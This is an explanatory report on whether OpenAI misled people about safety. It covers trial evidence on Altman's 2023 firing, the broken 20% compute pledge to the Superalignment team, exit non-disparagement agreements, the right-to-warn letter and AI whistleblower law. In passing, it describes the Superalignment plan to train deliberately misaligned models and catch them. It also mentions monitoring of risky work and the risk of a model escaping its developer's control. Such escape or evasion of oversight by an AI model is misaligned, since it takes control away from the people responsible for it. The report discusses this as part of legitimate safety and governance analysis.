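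Toner also described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Even if the directors had received an accurate report that the safety board had approved a model, the approval might therefore have meant less than they supposed.

Several witnesses had reasons to slant their evidence, though not all in the same direction. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. But Sutskever also still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him some reason to favour it. Toner had been in a dispute of her own. She published an article criticising OpenAI in October 2023, and Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her from the board.

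Sutskever's memo was not a neutral record. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he compiled the memo after the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not send it to Altman, because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear". Altman therefore had no chance to answer the allegations before the directors acted on them. Sutskever conceded that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

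The GPT-4 Turbo allegation depends on Murati, whose position is the most puzzling. Her evidence contributed to Altman's removal, yet she was the first to sign the employees' letter against it. Toner testified that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and hadn't realised that "she was the wind", according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

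Murati said her criticism was "completely management related". A document she wrote in September 2022 supports this. In it, she complained to Altman about constant panic, shifting priorities and a goal of $100 million in revenue. She could have found him untruthful and exhausting to work for and still believed the company would collapse without him. Her evidence supports the claim that Altman misinformed her about a safety check, but gives much less support to the idea that she thought OpenAI's models were unsafe.

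At the trial, Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety more directly. According to 97.9 WEVE, he said the conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was judging how dishonest management affects a company, and he did not tie that judgement to any test result or public claim.

### Altman's answers and the outcome

Altman testified in person on 12 May 2026. Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had sworn that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree. He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo asked if he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had occasionally lied, according to the Daily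 Journal. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said.

In those answers he rejected the general accusation but did not explain what he told Murati about the lawyers or the directors about the three enhancements. OpenAI's main defence was that Musk had sued because he could not get control of the company. Its lawyers also weakened some of the safety evidence by questioning the witnesses closely, most successfully in Sutskever's deposition. They got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company.

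The trial ended on 18 May without settling whether Altman had misled his colleagues about safety checks. A nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits. Even a ruling on the merits would have been about OpenAI's duties as a charity. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

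### The directors and the public

The directors probably received false information about safety. Toner said so first-hand, Hagey's insiders gave a specific example, and McCauley described under oath a general distrust consistent with both. But the most specific example, the three enhancements, comes from a newspaper's sources, and the best sworn evidence concerns something Altman said to Murati, who was an executive, not a director, and who caught the error before it affected the review.

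It is much harder to show that OpenAI told the public something false. Altman's alleged remarks about the safety board were all internal. Molo did challenge one public statement, Altman's 2023 testimony to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest he held through another company. The statement may have misled senators about his finances, but it wasn't a claim about safety.

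The sentence about "product safety or security" in the 2024 summary is the public statement that comes closest. It may well be true if read narrowly, because none of the three episodes shows that the directors thought a particular product was dangerous, and Campbell didn't think the model released in India was. The directors worried about whether they could believe what Altman told them, including about safety checks. But an ordinary reader would probably take the sentence to mean that safety had nothing to do with the firing, which Toner's account contradicts.

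WilmerHale had interviewed members of the old board, so it probably heard about at least some of the safety board episodes. If so, leaving them out of the summary looks like selective reporting, though the committee could have done so in good faith if it regarded them as minor examples of a management quarrel. Zilis testified that the firm had not shared with the public what really happened, which she called "more concerning than anything else". Musk's lawyers were representing her, so she wasn't a disinterested critic. Publishing the full report would be the simplest way to check her claim.

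The case clearly meets one of the four conditions for showing a gap, since Sutskever's memo records what an insider believed in 2023. The 2024 summary is a dated public statement, but it and the memo are not clearly about the same proposition, and no direct evidence shows that the people who issued it thought it misleading. Altman's statement to the directors about the three enhancements would come closer to meeting the conditions if it counted as public, but the evidence for it is unsworn and does not show what he knew when he spoke.

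## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment

Most of the statements about safety checks that Altman's colleagues accused him of making were private. But on 5 July 2023, four months before he was fired, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power for alignment. It also announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever was to lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

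In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two men set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". They wrote that OpenAI had no way to steer a superintelligent AI and that such a system could lead to human extinction. They planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. Before trusting it, they would use automated searches to look for bad behaviour in it. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that their methods caught the worst cases.

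A plan like this needs a lot of computing power, or "compute", so the size of the budget mattered. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What "secured to date" promised

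The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", which fixed the amount at the level of July 2023, while OpenAI was growing fast. Many people took it to mean a fifth of all of OpenAI's computing power, and the South China Morning Post ran a headline to that effect.

Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI had 100,000 identical chips in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. A fifth of that July total would be 20,000 chips, no matter how many the company bought later. Even if Superalignment had received all 20,000 on the first day and kept them, its share of OpenAI's chips would have halved every year.

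| Date | OpenAI's chips (invented) | Share if alignment gets 20,000 | Share if alignment gets 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 200,000 | 10% | 2.5% |
| July 2025 | 400,000 | 5% | 1.25% |
| July 2026 | 800,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| July 2027 | 1,600,000 | 1.25% | 0.3% |

The last column is there because OpenAI never explained how it would spread the 20% over the four years. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team didn't know whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. "Secured" is also vague, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. That would make the promised amount larger, but some of it could not have arrived in the first year.

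The announcement is also inconsistent about who would get the computing power. Its opening lines link the 20% to the new team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and expects many other teams to contribute. People in and around OpenAI generally understood the promise to be for the new team, Superalignment.

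### What the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever announced that he was leaving. On X, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, which made the research harder and harder to do. He did not mention the 20%. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

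Four days after Leike's posts, Fortune published a fuller account by Jeremy Kahn. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told him that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reset its allocations every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. The sources said leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

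Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing equity under OpenAI's exit agreements. They disagreed about the timing of the shortage. Five said it got worse after the board dispute of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another said the problem had been there from the start. A shortage that began in December 2023 could have resulted from office politics, whereas one that began in July would suggest that nobody had set the computing power aside.

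In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said most of that computing power was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

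A share of 1–2% does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise of 20%, because the two percentages may have different bases. The promise was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while the sources seem to have meant a share of what it had while the team existed. In the invented example, if OpenAI's total had reached 200,000 chips by the time the team closed, 1–2% would be 2,000 to 4,000 chips. That is at most a fifth of what the team should have had if the promise meant 20,000 chips throughout, but 40–80% of the amount due at 5,000 a year. If OpenAI had planned to deliver almost everything in the fourth year, the team was ahead of schedule when the company disbanded it.

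That last reading is an implausible account of what OpenAI meant. The company wanted the problem solved by July 2027, and withholding most of the computing power until the final twelve months would have made little sense. However, the announcement doesn't rule that reading out.

### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment. Altman had already replied to Leike on X, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then posted a longer statement, thanking Leike and saying that safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose with each model. They added that OpenAI would put more weight on testing the models it was developing and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. In the passages Fortune quoted, they neither defended nor withdrew the 20% pledge.

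That summer a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. On 1 August 2024 Altman posted that, "as we said last July", the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

Altman's version drops the words "secured to date" from the promise OpenAI made the previous July, which makes the promise bigger, since a fifth of a growing total keeps growing. But it also replaces superintelligence alignment with safety in general, which makes the promise much easier to keep. Computing power used to stop people misusing today's ChatGPT could count towards the 20% under the new wording, whereas the original promise excluded it because OpenAI had described Superalignment as an addition to its existing work on current models.

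### The teams that came afterwards

OpenAI said it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division so that they would not be isolated. There is a reasonable case for this, as Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Alignment researchers who work beside the people training the next model can test their ideas on it. But once alignment work shares a budget with everything else, outsiders have no separate team whose chips they could count. Several of the researchers soon left anyway. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 at least eight more people had followed Sutskever and Leike out of the company, including John Schulman, one of its founders.

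OpenAI next disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 and wrote publicly that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. His statement therefore doesn't contradict any particular safety claim.

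Campbell, whose evidence at the Musk trial covered the early release of GPT-4, had worked with Brundage. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that OpenAI told her team they could look for other jobs in the company. She left instead, telling colleagues that she could pursue safe AGI more effectively from outside. She also testified that OpenAI shifted its focus from research towards commercial products while she was there. Leike, who worked on a different team, had made a similar complaint about "shiny products".

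A month before Brundage left, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined as an intern in 2017. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and despite its name, it did not replace Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI broke up the seven-person team in early 2026 and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, a spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere.

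Achiam left in July 2026. His farewell message, which thezvi reprinted in full in *AI #179 Part 2*, was very different from Leike's. He called OpenAI's work an unmatched opportunity to improve human life and said that risk was "inextricable from progress". He wrote that keeping humanity safe would take "extraordinary effort", which the company should commit to while it pushed the technology forward. He argued that OpenAI was gathering power like that of a state, and the one large change he asked for was that it become steadily more democratic and more answerable to the people it affects.

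This is a polite criticism of how the company governs itself. Achiam didn't accuse OpenAI of misleading anyone about safety or of depriving his team of resources. He may have held back because he owned millions of dollars of OpenAI shares, as he told the court in May, but it is at least as likely that he meant what he wrote. His departure is often listed alongside Leike's, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) put it in a run of exits that included the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. People on such lists can have quite different reasons for leaving.

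OpenAI's best response to accounts of its safety teams closing came from Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee. He testified at trial that about 200 people worked on safety and that other teams had taken over some of the research of the two teams that closed in 2024 (Lopatto and Field, 2026). But that count included people who build guardrails, run evaluations and investigate abuse. The number working on the problem that Superalignment was set up to solve could be larger or smaller than the 25 people on that team in May 2024.

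### What OpenAI publishes now

OpenAI still describes its alignment work in public, mostly without giving numbers. In 2026 it announced a grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers. In the same post, OpenAI said it devotes "much of our internal alignment effort" to methods that can keep pace with more capable models, and that this work needs to be tightly integrated with the rest of development. It didn't state the total size of its alignment effort, so readers can't tell whether that total has grown.

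A second 20% figure emerged in August 2026, after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards following a breach at the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power used by whatever it covers. This does not fulfil the 2023 promise. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so if that work used a tenth of OpenAI's chips, the monitoring would use only another 2%. The monitoring is also a safeguard on present systems, whereas the promise was for research on future ones.

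Altman now talks about AI safety differently than he did in 2023, and he is open about the change in emphasis. He told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit well with much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reported.

### False, broken or badly worded

OpenAI's broken promise was a lie only if its leaders never meant to keep it. The best evidence of that comes from The New Yorker, which reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she believed this in July 2023, OpenAI's chief technology officer doubted the public promise when the company made it. But she may have reached that view later, as products competed for the same chips, and the quoted passage doesn't date the conversation. OpenAI's failure to define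 the 20% also counts against it, though this could reflect carelessness as easily as bad faith.

Leike and Sutskever, who signed the announcement, probably weren't lying, because they were asking for the computing power and other executives decided whether they got it. Leike later told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". He was describing its effect on staff and perhaps hinting at its purpose, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

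On the evidence so far, OpenAI broke the promise as its own staff understood it, and probably did so from early on. The wording is open to dispute, but this mostly helps OpenAI defend itself after the fact. The four years do not end until July 2027, and the original amount has become a much smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company has grown. In the invented example, the 20,000 chips had fallen to 2.5% of the total by July 2026. OpenAI may already have used that much computing power on alignment across all its teams, and if it has, it could easily say so.

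OpenAI kept to the letter of its promise if the computing power it has spent on superintelligence alignment since July 2023 is at least a fifth of what it had secured by that date. The comparison would have to measure the work the chips can do, because a thousand old chips can do much less than a thousand new ones. OpenAI sets allocations every quarter, so it ought to have most of the data. The first budget after the announcement would be the most useful document for judging whether the promise was honest. If that budget gave the team 2% with no plan for an increase, the people who approved it knew that the public figure was wrong.

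The 2023 announcement meets the first of the four conditions because it is public and dated. The sources' accounts concern nearly the same claim, apart from the confusion over whether the computing power was promised to the team or to the problem. However, no expression of doubt from July 2023 has surfaced, and it isn't clear that anyone who issued the promise disbelieved it then. The evidence of what the speaker knew is stronger for Altman's restatement of August 2024. Leike had complained publicly by then and Altman had answered him, so when Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to "at least 20%", he knew that the team's former head said it had struggled for computing power.

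## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the exit agreements

Some of the people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and anyone who refused risked losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars. The terms became public on 17 May 2024, the same week Leike and Sutskever left.

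### The exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which they earned gradually. They assumed that once equity had "vested", it was theirs to keep. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that the exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

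Five days later Vox published a follow-up based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A termination letter among them told employees to sign a general release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity, and the release contained the non-disparagement clause. In two cases the documents expired after only seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

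Another former employee took legal advice and refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his equity but told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, occasional events where a private company lets people sell their stakes. Without access to them, he might never have been able to sell his equity.

### OpenAI's explanation and reversal

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a new policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson said, "This statement reflects reality." The claim about the past may well have been true, but the threat could still have worked, because employees who signed for fear of losing their equity kept it.

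Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any of OpenAI's documents, and added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The leaked documents made both accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that contained the 60-day threat in plain language. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to decide who could sell. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his apology. The signature shows that he had the chance to know about these terms, but chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't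 read closely, so he may have been telling the truth. Emails between him and the lawyers who drafted the papers would be better evidence of what he knew.

On 22 May OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) confirmed the next day that the release covered most former staff. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post collecting many of the participants' statements, shows that some of the messages were weaker than others. It quotes one email "releasing" its recipient from the clause and another saying only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention the company could later change.

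*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, but found only five who had publicly reported their release. The release was probably much broader than those five reports suggest. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, said his release email allowed him to criticise the company but not to mention that the agreement had existed, so he stayed quiet until he had asked for permission. Piper said that about half a dozen former employees she knew had all told her of their release, and that most people who received the email never mentioned it publicly.

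OpenAI was less clear about the right to sell equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they now worked. CNBC then reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. These statements can both be true, since the spokesperson was describing the price and CNBC the amount.

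Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though without the threat to equity. One of its founders wrote in 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. The founder said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms on 1 June. The founder first suggested that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence. Anthropic then said that everyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so.

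### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and would not sign the exit agreement. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was around 85% of his family's net worth. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision, and it restored his equity after the story broke.

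He said that he had joined hoping OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that it never did. He told The New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. If he remembered this correctly, Altman knew of his doubts a year before the public did.

After he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He could say publicly that he had lost confidence in the company, but he couldn't describe the internal documents or meetings that had led him to lose it. Agreements like his probably explain much of the vagueness that Platformer found in the right-to-warn letter.

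Beth Barnes, who founded the outside evaluator METR after leaving OpenAI, had signed the exit agreement. She said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She had still felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She blamed confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over people who want to work with them, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. This is one person's experience, and Barnes had more standing than most former employees. But it suggests that many doubts would stay private even if non-disparagement clauses were abolished.

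The agreements also make friendly farewells harder to interpret. When Sutskever resigned, about six months after his memo accusing Altman of lying, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have believed it, but Piper later reported that he had a mutual non-disparagement agreement, and if he had already signed it, he could hardly have written the opposite.

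### Who signed the letter, and what they argued

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

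Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of a frontier developer to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about at either company and had signed because any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust, so his signature is not evidence of private doubt. The four current OpenAI employees who signed may have doubted specific claims, but a shared letter can't show which ones.

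The signatories did not trust every AI company to voluntarily share what it knows about the risks of its systems. They wrote that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, weak duties to inform governments and no duty to inform the public. They argued that without effective regulation, a company's own staff are best placed to hold it to account, but broad confidentiality agreements allow them to raise concerns only with the company itself.

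They also thought ordinary whistleblower law would not help, because it mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. Suppose an engineer discovers that a new model gives useful help with building a biological weapon, and that the company plans to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the engineer has no violation to report, and the company may be able to fire him for telling the government.

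Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how patchy American whistleblower law still is. A federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private-sector workers are usually protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal conduct.

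Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not the conduct is legal, or by outlawing more of the dangerous conduct. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* points out that even a safety rule that is hard to enforce can help, because employees can report a company for breaking it. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees pro bono, also urged the companies themselves to adopt the letter's principles.

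### Testing the four principles

The letter listed four principles for companies to commit to. The first was to drop any agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risk, and never to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. Separate confidentiality agreements would still protect trade secrets, so this commitment would free employees to say less than they might expect. For example, a former employee could call a published safety framework weak but could not reveal that the company had ignored it.

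Under the second principle, companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Secrets would reach only a few people, though the independent organisation would need good security. Anonymity is harder to guarantee, because a complaint about a test result that only four people saw would leave only four suspects.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account shows why employees might want anonymity even when they write to their own directors. He worked on the Superalignment team and wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models from foreign spies. After a serious security incident, he shared it with the board. He says the company gave him an official warning for doing so, later fired him, and told him the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned. OpenAI's stated reason was that he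 had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers, but he says he had removed anything confidential first. A spokesperson later told The New York Times that his concerns did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the company's personnel records.

The third principle was to support a culture of open criticism in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, replied that this culture already existed. He said people at the leading companies had talked constantly in public about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their leaders had allowed and even supported it. Many had, but Achiam's examples were of people discussing the risks of AI in general, which is safer for an employee than saying that their own employer has misdescribed a test. It would also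 be hard to show that a company had broken a promise about its culture.

Under the fourth principle, which was much more controversial, companies would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Until such a process existed, employees would be free to go straight to the public.

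Achiam called this "obviously crazy". He argued that it would let safety staff disclose whatever they liked on their own judgement, and that some confidential information from AI companies is dangerous in itself. His first point is an exaggeration, because the letter sets conditions on disclosure. But the letter doesn't name anyone to decide whether a process is adequate, whether it has failed or whether a disclosure was necessary. In practice the employee would decide first, and the company would have promised to accept that decision.

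The danger of a disclosure depends heavily on its content. An employee who reveals that a company skipped a required test for biological risks gives a terrorist little help, but one who publishes the prompts that got past the filter might give a lot. A narrower version of the principle could protect the first disclosure and not the second. Achiam said he would have accepted a policy limited to discussing risks without confidential material, but that policy would not protect the disclosure about the skipped test either.

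He also expected the principle to damage trust inside companies, because product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought the researchers might publicly attack a launch. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues often included her in launch discussions even though they knew she might delay the launch. Her experience answers only part of his objection, because a colleague who objects in a meeting is less of a threat than one who might leak the minutes to a newspaper.

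*OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* supports the first three principles but argues that the fourth goes too far. It proposes that people break confidentiality only in an extreme case and accept the consequences, though it calls protection from being sued or blacklisted a reasonable minimum. This rule would discourage frivolous leaks, but it would also favour people who can afford to lose their jobs, who aren't necessarily the ones who know most.

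Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, defended the fourth principle as a way to make companies build internal processes that work. If a company knows that ignored complaints may become public, it has a reason to deal with them. This is the best argument for the principle, and it doesn't require anyone to leak often.

OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. Its spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company also pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment.

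### From the letter to Congress and the regulators

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, alleging that OpenAI's contracts with its employees were illegal. In a later letter, dated 1 July 2024, they asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from bringing it their concerns. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, as saying that the company's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect". A month later, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be keeping staff from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

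In September 2024, William Saunders gave a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a more specific warning than the letter's. He testified that, for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Security records could confirm or refute this claim, but not the letter's general alarm. His testimony also fits Aschenbrenner's concern about security, though the two had worked on the same team and may have relied on some of the same information. It probably gave little help to a thief, because Saunders was describing past flaws.

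Later in 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Askell had said in June that Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for reporting possible breaches of its safety framework. A company can withdraw or ignore such policies, so the more important changes have been in the law.

### California's law

SB 53, the frontier AI act that California passed in September 2025, addresses the gap in whistleblower law in two ways. It makes some unsafe or misleading conduct illegal, and it lets certain employees report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law.

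The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can now report a violation of the act to the state with protection from retaliation. Violations include the misleading statements the act bans and a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. An engineer who thinks a system card misrepresents a risk covered by the act can therefore report that concern to the state. Such a report would be unusually good evidence of a gap between public claims and private doubts, because it would be dated and about a particular claim.

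The right to report a danger that isn't illegal is narrower. It belongs to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, though it is unclear how many people that covers. The danger must come from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act also covers only certain causes, such as a model that helps to make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A cyberattack in which a person directs the model doesn't qualify, however large. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the act's exclusion of lawful federal government activity, noting that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful.

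SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill included them, according to the California Assembly analysis. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, find the protections inadequate as written but think the state could make up for much of this by interpreting them generously.

Under the act, large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform the board every quarter. If Aschenbrenner's memo had gone through such a channel, the directors should have heard about it without learning who wrote it. But the act doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. It also doesn't guarantee anonymity for reports to the attorney general or explicitly protect disclosure to the public.

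Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers may not use a rule or contract to stop covered employees from making protected reports. OpenAI therefore probably could not use its old exit agreement to stop such an employee from reporting to the attorney general, but it might still be able to stop a former employee from criticising the company on television. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it far more.

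### Federal bills and European law

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect employees nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill was still in the Senate committee responsible for it in June 2026, although 22 groups had backed it in a letter to that committee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

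That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered the defence bill the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

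Other proposals in Congress could weaken California's SB 53. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them. Whether SB 53's protections for employees survived would depend on the final wording.

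European law comes closest to the fourth principle. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public if they have reported a breach of EU law to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They can go public at once if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act. Employees can reveal trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to expose the breach. Courts and national authorities, not the employee alone, ultimately judge whether those conditions were met, which answers much of Achiam's objection. But the directive depends on a breach of the rules, so it doesn't fully cover conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

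| Principle | What is now law | What companies have promised |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no threat to vested equity | In part. California bars contracts that block protected reports, but not every ban on public criticism. | OpenAI dropped its standard clause and the threat to equity. Anthropic said it was removing its clauses. |
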